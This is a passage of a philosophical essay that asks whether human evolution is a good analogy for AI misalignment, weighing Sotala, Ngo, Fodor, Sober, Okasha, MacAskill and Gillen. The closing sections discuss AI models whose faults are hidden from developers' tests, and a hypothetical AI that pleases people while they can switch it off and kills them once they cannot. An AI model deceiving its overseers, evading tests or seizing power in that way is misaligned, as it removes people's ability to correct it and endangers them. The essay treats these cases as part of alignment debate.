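These parts don't have fixed weights, however, because they multiply. An organism that dies young has no offspring however attractive it would have been, and one that lives to a great age without reproducing has no offspring either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious people have four children if they reach adulthood and bold people have five:

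| | Chance of reaching adulthood | Expected children |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous place, cautious | 80% | 3.2 |
| Dangerous place, bold | 50% | 2.5 |
| Safe place, cautious | 98% | 3.92 |
| Safe place, bold | 95% | 4.75 |

Caution is the better temperament only in the dangerous place. To say that someone cares too much about survival, we have to work out how much survival adds to the total where they live, which brings back the single number that the repair was meant to replace.

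The number of added goals also depends on how finely we divide fitness into parts, and can be anything from all of a person's motives to none of them. Sexual desire with contraception serves mating but not conceiving children, so whether it counts as an addition depends on which of the two we list as a part. Eating sucralose does nothing for survival or for getting energy, but it counts as a success if one of the parts is eating sweet food. We could go on dividing until the list of parts was the list of human motives, and then nobody could have an added goal.

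Sotala's view is near the fine end of this range. One of his readers wondered how it could ever make a false prediction. It might be like observing that selection favoured people with two eyes and that people have two eyes. The reader suggested that the view might really be claiming that people still value what selection favoured, even though they live in very different surroundings. That claim would have been false if, for example, city life had removed all interest in children.

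But he still needs to say which description of a trait selection favoured. A taste for sweet things and a taste for sweet things that supply energy would have led human ancestors to the same ripe fruit, so we can't tell from their success which one was selected. Taste buds detect sweet molecules and don't measure energy, which shows what evolved but not whether the objective was sweetness or energy. A person who enjoys diet drinks has an added goal only if the objective was energy.

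### Whether any gene is an end for evolution

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that the distinction between ends and means does not apply to evolution at all. One could try to classify genes as "instrumental", because they help an organism reproduce, or "terminal", because they are what all the others exist to pass on. The genes for chlorophyll in plants look terminal, because they hardly change and other genes evolve in ways that help plants survive and pass them on. Treating them as the purpose of a plant would even lead to correct predictions.

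Ngo says there are nevertheless no terminal genes. Some genes evolved early and later genes came to depend on them, so replacing an early gene would damage too much else. If a mutation could replace the chlorophyll genes with something better without breaking what depends on them, selection would favour it.

One critic replies that Ngo has forgotten the central idea of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that the gene is the best candidate for the unit of evolution. An organism is a temporary coalition of genes, and any gene that can spread at the others' expense will do so, as the t-haplotype does in mice. On this view, each gene is its own end. The critic is right that selection can favour one gene against the rest. But if each gene is an end relative to itself and a means relative to the other genes, no gene is an end for evolution as a whole, as Ngo concluded.

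Another participant proposed that evolution does have one terminal goal, to speed up the production of entropy (roughly, the spreading out of energy), with organisms as the means. Someone could fit this objective to the same history too.

Ngo thinks human values work like genes. People start with a few early goals and find means to achieve them. Those means become goals themselves, which need further means. He would describe a person's goals by how much power they have over other goals and how easily they can be replaced, without assuming that some are essentially ends. A critic compares this to a company whose founders hire staff. Some employees become hard to dismiss, and the company can end up serving its managers. The critic accepts that this happens but asks why the founders should welcome it if they could prevent it.

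The distinction between means and ends works better for human motives than for genes. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, while someone who likes chocolate will still like it after reading about sugar. A goal that depends on a belief like this is a means, so we can identify a person's means by changing their beliefs and seeing which goals disappear. Selection has no beliefs to change, so this test can't tell us what its ends are. Ngo's account also makes it puzzling that people can work at a job for years without coming to love it, or love something the first time they try it.

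### By-products

Bones are white because of the calcium salts that make them hard. The hardness helped animals survive, and the whiteness was a by-product. A human motive that arose in the same way would be the nearest thing in biology to an added goal.

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made such traits famous in a 1979 paper usually known as *Spandrels*. Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces left between the arches that hold up a dome, so any dome built on arches has them. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect put them there to hold mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of making the same mistake by inventing a use for every feature of an organism.

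Queller (1995) calls their paper a polemic and "a rhetorical masterpiece", and says that other biologists had already answered its arguments against adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits by what selection favoured. *Spandrels and trait delimitation* (2019) gives it more credit, describing it as a spur to research on how an organism's development limits the variation available to selection, although the 2019 paper's subtitle denies that there is any such thing as "architectural constraint". The problem of delimiting traits resembles the earlier problem of choosing features. Whether whiteness is a separate trait or part of having hard bones depends on how a biologist divides the animal into traits. Still, everyone in this dispute can agree that selection for one property may cause another to spread too.

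The best-known candidate among human motives is music, which the psychologist Steven Pinker called "auditory cheesecake". People enjoy cheesecake because they evolved a taste for fat and sugar, not for cheesecake itself, and Pinker thinks music likewise stimulates pleasures that evolved for other reasons. *Evolutionary Musicology Meets Embodied Cognition* reports an argument on Pinker's side of the dispute, that birdsong may well be an adaptation, but birds evolved it separately, and humans' closest primate relatives do little that resembles music.

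Rival explanations for why humans make music go back to Darwin, who suggested that early men used it to compete for women. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* objects that courtship doesn't explain why people make music at work, in mourning and before war, or why children enjoy it. Other researchers have proposed that music strengthens the bonds within a group, calms infants, coordinates labour or helps people remember important information. *Three evolutionary functions of human music* adds defending against predators, obtaining food and preparing for war to these proposed functions.

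According to *The origins of music in auditory scene analysis*, researchers don't agree on whether music is an adaptation or a cultural creation. Music exists in every society and appears early in children, which is consistent with adaptation but doesn't establish it, because a by-product of something universal, such as the ability to learn language, would be universal too. *Brain disorders and the biological role of music* finds no agreement even on whether a single evolutionary principle could explain music.

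If Pinker is right, enjoying music is an added goal in a stronger sense than enjoying sucralose. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors reproduce, much as heading for the end of the level in CoinRun earned the agent its reward throughout training. A taste for music would have come along with other abilities without ever helping. This conclusion requires only a difference between what caused reproductive success and what accompanied it, not that anyone or anything pursued fitness as an objective. Evidence could show the conclusion to be wrong. But a harmless by-product doesn't show that selection failed. If a love of music had greatly reduced reproduction, selection would probably have weakened it.

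Biology also has something that resembles an omitted goal. Yudkowsky says that ancestral diets of leaves and nuts reliably supplied vitamins and minerals, so bread that lacks them doesn't taste bad to us. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* says that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious. People always needed these nutrients to be healthy, but a craving for them would have made no difference while nearly everyone got enough.

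### Children and family size

The most important human motive for this argument is the wish to have children. Yudkowsky's version treats contraception as one of the technologies that broke the link between human behaviour and fitness. Sotala replies that sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children. People also want children and want to look after them, including children who aren't their own. A baby needs years of care, so a parent who didn't want to keep it alive would have left few descendants even without contraception.

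Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala draws on *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of child-rearing across cultures. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children, because each additional child was a heavy burden on people who were always moving. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. In a study of Ayoreo foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farming families, whose children could work from an early age, were larger. Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires and a flexible way of weighing them, and that this weighing still works "the way it always has".

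One critic objects that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because it comes after a dangerous pregnancy that has already used a great deal of the mother's energy. The critic adds that contraception has large effects wherever it is introduced. Sotala accepts that infanticide and contraception aren't equivalent. His examples show that people weighed children against other things long before modern technology, but they don't show that people today make the same choices foragers would.

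The human population grew slowly for most of the past. If it grew from ten thousand to ten million over 8,000 generations, each woman had, on average, about 2.002 children who survived to have children of their own. Having two surviving children is therefore not unusual in human history. The difference today is that many people who could feed and raise six choose to have two, one or none.

Current figures partly support Sotala. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so up to 78% had or wanted them. But the United Nations estimated in 2024 that world fertility was about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady when few children die. South Korea's rate was about 0.75. If it stayed there, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

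Sotala replies that birth rates have been falling for only a short time and may not continue to, and that most people still want children. His critic says that women today have fewer children than they want. If so, the desire for children has weakened less than birth rates have fallen. Most people's goals therefore still include having children. But foragers limited their families when food was scarce and children were hard to carry, while the lowest birth rates today are in countries with plenty of food. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to forager attitudes. That might explain a preference for small families, but a forager population with South Korea's birth rate would have disappeared within a few centuries.

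## Whether a goal can be an error when nothing intended otherwise

People who choose to have few or no children aren't making a mistake by their own standards. When Eliezer Yudkowsky says that humans broke alignment with fitness, he must be using some other standard.

One standard by which a goal can be wrong is a designer's intention. An engineer who wants a robot to collect coins can say that a robot which runs past them has the wrong goal. Another standard is biological function. A heart that can't pump is defective, although nobody designed it. Philosophers call pumping the heart's selected-effect function because that effect explains why selection kept hearts. A third standard is a scoring rule that an observer has chosen. A timber merchant might score trees by how straight their trunks are, but a low score doesn't make an oak defective.

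Natural selection has no mind, so it can't intend anything or choose a scoring rule. Biologists can score people by how many gene copies they leave, but a low score is a failure only for someone who wants a high one. If natural selection supplies any standard for human goals, it must be the functional one.

### How a heart can malfunction

In his 1973 paper "Functions", the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is something it does that explains why it is there. People have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a noise that helps doctors diagnose illness, but that isn't why people have them, so helping doctors isn't the heart's function.

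Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed accounts in which natural selection explains why organs exist. Hearts remained common because they pumped blood, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes such views as grounding functions fully in selection, without relying on psychological ideas such as design or purpose.

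A heart can malfunction because the past determines what its function is, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. Failure can also be common. Millikan points out that nearly all sperm fail to fertilize an egg, but fertilization is still their function because the few that succeed explain why animals keep producing sperm.

Forward-looking accounts define a trait's function by what it tends to contribute to survival and reproduction now, rather than by its past. Suppose a dark moth lives among pale tree trunks after the soot has gone. On a backward-looking account, its colour still has the function of hiding it from birds but fails to do so, whereas on a forward-looking account the colour no longer has that function. A function could also be defined either by what first made a trait spread or by what has kept it common since. Feathers, for example, may have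 spread because they kept animals warm and stayed common because they helped with flight.

### Motives that fail and motives that are missing

If the function of the taste for sweetness is to lead people to energy, then the taste fails to perform its function when someone drinks a diet drink. But when someone eats sugar until they become ill, the taste performs that function too well. The illness counts as a functional failure only if we describe the function more broadly, for example as leading people to food that is good for them.

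Even then, the person's tongue and brain need not be damaged. Many philosophers would reserve "malfunction" for damaged mechanisms and say that here a normal mechanism is operating in abnormal conditions. For example, a diver's lungs don't malfunction when they fail to get oxygen from water.

Performing a function also isn't the same as increasing fitness:

| | Does the taste lead to energy? | Likely effect on reproduction |
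|---|---|---|
| A hungry forager eats ripe fruit | Yes | Helps |
| A well-fed person eats too much sugar | Yes | Harms, through illness |
| A well-fed person has sucralose instead | No | May help, by replacing the sugar |

Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example is sucralose, which defeats the function of the taste for sweet food. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that overeating sweet food damages health and fertility, so drinking sucralose may increase people's fitness and bring them closer to what a personified evolution would have wanted.

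To show that someone who doesn't care about fitness has a functional defect, we would need to find a mechanism that spread because it made people care about fitness. Similarly, we don't call humans blind for being unable to see most ultraviolet light, although bees can see it, because no part of the human eye has the function of detecting it. Someone who can't see anything, by contrast, has a visual system that fails to do what their ancestors' did.

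No mechanism seems to have the function of giving humans a desire for inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* observes that nobody had an explicit concept of such fitness before the 20th century, and that human brains don't check whether sex could lead to reproduction before making it pleasant. Selection can't have kept a desire for fitness because of its effects if nobody had the desire. So a mind without that desire isn't missing anything that a mechanism has the function of providing.

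A parent who feels nothing for their newborn baby is a better candidate for a functional failure, because parental concern very probably spread by keeping babies alive. We would still need evidence that something had failed in a particular case. If Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* is right that selection gave people a flexible way of weighing children against other things, the motives of a person who wants no children may all be working normally.

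A mechanism's failure to perform its function isn't always bad. Sotala thinks selection favoured sexual jealousy in some circumstances. If so, a person who never feels jealous may have a mechanism that fails in this way, but neither they nor their partner has any reason to want it repaired.

A defender of the evolutionary argument could describe functions even more broadly. Selection keeps a trait because it contributes to reproduction, so perhaps every motive has the function of increasing fitness. Sexual desire would then fail its function whenever a couple uses contraception. We can accept this description, but it also applies to the heart. A heart helps an animal reproduce without wanting anything, and no one would say it has omitted the goal of reproduction. So a mechanism can have the function of bringing something about without having the function of making anyone want it.

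Added goals aren't errors in terms of function either. If a love of music is a by-product, it has no selected-effect function, so it can't fail to perform one.

### Objections to selected-effect functions

William Harvey explained in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. If Harvey could know the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, it seems strange to say that the function depends on selection. Neander replies, in a paper in the anthology *Nature's Purposes*, that she is analysing what modern biologists mean by "function", and that there is no reason to expect Harvey to have meant exactly the same thing.

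The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy's heart would pump as well as his, but it would have no selected-effect function because it would have no history of selection. Defenders of the selected-effect theory usually accept this result, since they want to explain real organisms. But in real organisms too, a trait produced by a useful mutation has no selected-effect function when it first appears, however much it helps.

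Paul Sheldon Davies argues that the theory can't even explain malfunction. If selection favoured things that pump, then a heart that can't pump isn't one of the things selection favoured, and there is no reason to say it has their function. The usual answer is that it belongs with them by descent, because it developed in the same place, and from copies of the same genes, as hearts that did pump. I think this answer works for hearts, but it is harder to apply to motives, because people disagree about which feelings and habits are parts of one inherited mechanism.

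Robert Cummins defined a part's function without reference to its history, as what the part contributes to some ability of a larger system. The heart's pumping helps the body deliver oxygen. But its noise helps a hospital diagnose illness, so the noise also has a function if that is the ability someone wants to explain. Functions therefore depend partly on an observer's interests, and the account gives no obvious standard for judging a heart that contributes nothing. Allen and Bekoff (1994) conclude that biology needs both this notion of function and the historical one, and that neither refers to the motives of a conscious designer.

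Garson extends selected-effect functions beyond reproduction. On his theory, a thing can also acquire a function by lasting longer than its rivals because of what it does. Connections in the brain don't have offspring, for example, but some persist because their activity proved useful while others disappear. Garson requires the competitors to form a population whose members affect one another's chances. Stones scattered on a beach don't meet this condition, so hard stones don't acquire the function of being hard by outlasting soft ones.

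If Garson is right, some motives get their functions from learning within a lifetime. A liking for diet drinks might have the function of getting a person something sweet, and it would perform this function perfectly even as the inherited taste for sweetness failed to lead the person to energy. One desire would then have several functional standards, none of them fitness.

### Fodor's frogs

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raises a more radical objection, which would remove selected-effect functions altogether. He considers frogs that snap at flies. Nearly all the small black things in the air where the frogs live are flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small black things catch the same food and leave the same number of offspring. Fodor asks which aim selection favoured.

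The success of frogs that snapped can't settle whether selection was for snapping at flies or at black things, because it fits both answers. We need to know what would have happened if most of the black things had been something other than flies, such as metal pellets. Fodor thinks that only the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or a law about which traits win, could settle what selection was for.

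A breeder's intentions can settle which trait is being selected for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because she has money in mind. Natural selection has no intentions. Fodor rejects Steven Pinker's claim that the mind's ultimate goal is "maximizing the number of copies of the genes that created it". He argues that nobody designed the mind and that natural selection doesn't care about anything.

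Fodor also doubts that there are laws of selection, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being green may help an animal hide on a green background but not on a brown one. Being large may protect it from predators, or make it too slow to escape them. So he concludes that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one selection was for, and that natural selection can't explain why animals have the traits they do.

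Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the argument in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. *It Got Eaten*, in the London Review of Books, explains that they dispute the account of how selection changes populations, but not that all life has common ancestors.

### The reply from causes

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, argues that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and what causes what doesn't depend on a mind. Every heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but selection was for pumping, because only the pumping helped animals reproduce.

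Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept this reasoning elsewhere. If whisky with ice makes someone tipsy, they agree that we can find out which ingredient is responsible by serving each without the other. Sober says that biologists can do the same with hearts. They could muffle the noise while letting the heart pump, or stop the pumping while keeping the noise. If two genes always occur together, researchers can disable each in turn and see which one affects reproduction. The scientists who do these experiments have minds, but the causes they discover were already there.

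Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* similarly replies that reproductive success can depend on only one of two linked traits, just as a breeder can choose one and ignore the other.

Sober also defends laws of selection, with an example from R. A. Fisher. Suppose 80 males and 20 females together have 200 offspring. Each of the offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 2.5 offspring and females average 10. A mother who raised five daughters can therefore expect 50 grandchildren, while one who raised five sons can expect 12.5, so there is selection for having daughters. The same reasoning applies to any population where mating is random and raising a son takes as many resources as raising a daughter. If females were in the majority, there would be selection for having sons. The model therefore covers cases that haven't happened, which is what Fodor wanted from a law.

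Sober argues that Fodor's argument fails whether or not Fisher's model, which is mathematical, counts as a law. If laws can be mathematical, there are laws of selection. If they have to be discovered by observation, mathematical models can still support claims about what would have happened without being laws. Dependence on context doesn't rule out laws either, since there is a law of gravity even though the gravitational force on the earth depends on the position of every other body.

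Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object to Sober's toy, in which balls fall through holes of different sizes. Someone sieving flour wants what goes through, and someone panning for gold wants what stays behind. Whether the toy selects for being small or for being large seems to depend on what the user wants. Sober agrees, but says that in either case selection is for size and not colour. He adds that nobody needs to stipulate a winner in nature, since selection there is for traits that enhance survival and reproduction.

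This gives natural selection a direction, but not an intention or a goal that minds are supposed to share. For example, selection for pumping produced hearts that pump, but it didn't give them a desire to reproduce.

Sober's reply is convincing about hearts, but the frog case is harder. The noise of a heart does nothing to keep an animal alive, whereas a frog catches flies by responding to small black things. An experiment with metal pellets would confirm that frogs need the food, but it wouldn't show whether the function of snapping is to hit small black things, to catch flies or to get food, since all three belong to the same chain of causes. Neander prefers a description close to what the frog can detect, while Millikan prefers one that mentions food. The taste for sweetness raised the same difficulty about whether selection favoured sweetness or energy.

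Fodor's argument also covers parental love. Genes have no preferences, he says, so they can't settle whether selection favoured parents who really care about their children or parents who care only about spreading their genotypes. We can instead examine what parents care about. Nate Soares asks whether people would stop valuing their children if the children swapped their genomes for silicon, and expects most would not. A parent who would go on loving them cares about the children and not the DNA, whatever helped that love to spread. The history of selection can explain why a motive exists, but it may not be the best evidence of what the motive is for.

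### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

Biologists often write as if organisms had goals, which Samir Okasha calls agential thinking. In the standard case, according to the University of Bristol's summary of his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, biologists treat an organism as an agent pursuing survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies for achieving that goal.

Okasha thinks treating natural selection itself as an agent is much harder to justify than treating organisms as agents. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, describes the popular version of selection as an agent, in which Mother Nature chooses the best traits and discards the worst.

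Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that his main condition for treating something as an agent is "unity of purpose", which means that an organism's traits have to work towards a common goal, usually its own fitness. A bird's wings, eyes and appetite all help it to survive and breed, so the comparison with an agent is useful. The comparison works less well for a male mouse with the t-haplotype, which spreads at the expense of the mouse's other genes.

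Natural selection does badly on this test. It can spread both the t-haplotype and alleles that suppress it. In the example with helpers, it left everyone with fewer offspring. We could call all of this the work of one agent only if we gave that agent a purpose that changed with each gene and each generation.

Gardner (2019) thinks that Okasha asks the wrong question by examining how well the concept of an agent describes living things. In Gardner's view, scientists should judge a concept by whether it helps them make testable predictions.

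Sex ratios show why one might agree with him. Suppose that a few female wasps lay their eggs in the same place, and that the offspring mate there before the daughters leave. If we imagine each mother trying to have as many grandchildren as possible, she shouldn't produce many sons, because they would compete with one another for the same mates. In W. D. Hamilton's simplest model, when n mothers share a site, the best proportion of sons is

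(n − 1) / 2n

The predicted proportion of sons is 25% for two mothers and 40% for five, and it approaches Fisher's 50% as the number of mothers grows. A lone mother should have only enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Biologists have found many wasps that fit this pattern. Comparing wasps with the prediction is useful even if they don't calculate anything or want grandchildren.

Daniel Dennett was more willing than Okasha to talk about selection as if it were an agent. He held that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires if doing so reliably predicts its behavior. He also thought that evolution produces reasons that nobody has in mind. For example, a young cuckoo has a good reason to push other eggs out of the nest, since it will get more food. The cuckoo doesn't know this reason, and nobody else does until a biologist works it out.

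Peter Godfrey-Smith has accused biologists who think this way of "Darwinian paranoia". According to *Agential thinking*, Dennett called this a brilliant stroke of propaganda against a useful way of thinking, and replied that Godfrey-Smith had offered no good examples or extended argument.

We can apply Dennett's test to the claim that evolution wanted humans to maximize their fitness. If Mother Nature were an engineer who wanted this and could foresee modern technology, we would predict that people find condoms disgusting, but they don't. We can improve the prediction by assuming that she had no foresight and could use only the mutations that happened to occur. But an engineer who has never considered condoms has no intention about them, so people who use them aren't defying her. Dennett's approach may well justify saying that there was a reason for the taste for sweetness, but not that evolution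 intended people to keep serving fitness after their surroundings changed.

### Whether trying makes a difference

The argument about AI compares evolution, which intended nothing, with developers, who do intend something. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims, in a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, accepts evolution as a good way to explain that training doesn't automatically produce the intended behaviour in new conditions, but he thinks it is a poor guide to how difficult alignment will be.

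MacAskill thinks the most basic difference between evolution and AI development is that evolution wasn't trying in any meaningful sense to produce beings that would maximize fitness in new environments, while AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can test an AI in many different environments, including some chosen to make it fail. They can also shape an individual mind in detail during training and look inside it, at least to a limited extent. And they can train against a general desire to copy itself or gain power, which natural selection tended to reward.

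Jeremy Gillen replies that MacAskill has misread the argument. He says the book uses evolution, along with several examples from AI, to show only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. To reach its conclusion, the book needs the further premises that some of these complications are hard to notice and some are hard to correct. Some may appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own goals or built new AIs. What developers intend doesn't make the outcome of a single training run easier to predict, so Gillen thinks the differences MacAskill points out bear on the later premises and not on the comparison with evolution.

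One critic finds this reading too generous to the book, which doesn't carefully separate a single training run from the whole process of development. Gillen explains that by a single run he means only the automatic adjustment of the model, without people examining the results and making changes. The critic answers that this definition of training is very narrow, and that the book should then have explained what happens when developers do examine the results.

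Gillen is right that developers' intentions don't affect a model directly. Two developers who use the same model, data, training program and random choices will get the same result even if they want different things. But as MacAskill points out, developers act on their intentions by testing, discarding and retraining models, and a forecast about the finished model has to account for this.

How much testing helps depends on which faults the tests can reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of every 100 training runs produce a model with the intended goals. If tests reveal the fault in 40 of the other 50, and developers discard those models, 10 of the remaining 60 are faulty, or about 17%. If tests reveal only 10 of the faults, 40 of the remaining 90 are faulty, or about 44%. We can't learn from evolution which case is closer to the truth, because nobody was testing human ancestors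 or discarding the ones with unwanted goals.

One supporter of the comparison thinks the most important faults will be hidden. Humans went from having few options to being able to remake their surroundings, and an AI might go through a similar change if it became able to seize power. Developers can't safely give it that power as a test, and it might not believe a simulation. This is a serious reason to doubt the tests, but it concerns AI and would apply even if humans had turned out to care about fitness.

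Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He warns that an AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too confused to count as clear goals, and that it might not care even if they were clear. The warning is fair, but developers and the public do have wishes, however confused, so they can say that an AI that ignores those wishes has gone wrong. Nobody can say that human goals have gone wrong in this sense, because natural selection has no wishes to ignore.

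### A weak version and a strong version

Sotala drew a similar distinction in a discussion with the critic who had objected to his moth-breeder example. He concluded that people use the evolutionary argument to make two claims, one stronger than the other.

In the weak version, human motives originally increased fitness and still operate today, though their effects on fitness are now very different. The reason a process produced a motive doesn't determine what the motive does later. So if we train an AI to pursue a goal in one setting, we have no particular reason to expect it to pursue that goal once the setting changes enough. Sotala accepts this.

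In the strong version of the argument, selection optimized humans for inclusive fitness and they now do things unrelated to it, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its training goal that the goal becomes practically unrecognizable. Sotala rejects this because he thinks people mostly still act on the desires selection gave them.

The weak version doesn't need natural selection to have had an objective. Sotala describes it in terms of evolution's "intent", but we can describe it in terms of selected effects instead. For the taste for sweetness, we compare the effect that made it spread with an effect it has now, and that comparison holds even if selection had no overall aim.

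The strong version, that humans have gone a long way from what evolution optimized them for, does need an objective and a way to measure the distance from it. Sotala argues that human behaviour can be explained just as well by evolution never having consistently optimized for a single thing as by a sudden departure from fitness. Even if we agreed on an objective, one species' departure from it would be little evidence of how far an AI will depart from a different objective after a different kind of training.

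The critic doesn't defend the strong version as Sotala states it, but thinks the weak version is enough to make an AI catastrophe plausible, because some drives specify an outcome and leave the actions open. Blinking is hardly more than a fixed behaviour, but a desire for knowledge could lead our ancestors to taste unfamiliar plants and lead modern people to launch rockets. For most of human history, nobody tried to eradicate smallpox. When people eventually tried, they had no new drive to eradicate diseases. They had always feared death and cared about others, and had now found an effective way to act on both.

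An AI could change its behaviour in the same way, without any change in its drive. The critic imagines one that has always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it gets more squiggles by keeping them happy. Once they can't, it gets more by killing them. The story doesn't depend on whether its training had one fixed objective or several that changed over time.

Sotala replies that new behaviour doesn't have to mean unrecognizable values. People in the distant past would have understood a story about healers who destroyed a disease forever. A warrior from a society that admired killing might despise life in a modern office, but we can understand his desire for respect and power, and he might learn to satisfy it in our society. Sotala thinks we would generally be happy with the result if an AI's goals carried over to new situations as human goals have.

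This is reassuring about drives that were good for other people to begin with. But we can understand the warrior's values and still not want him to rule us. The squiggle-maker's desire was never one people would have chosen, so it could stay the same in every new situation and still be a disaster for them.
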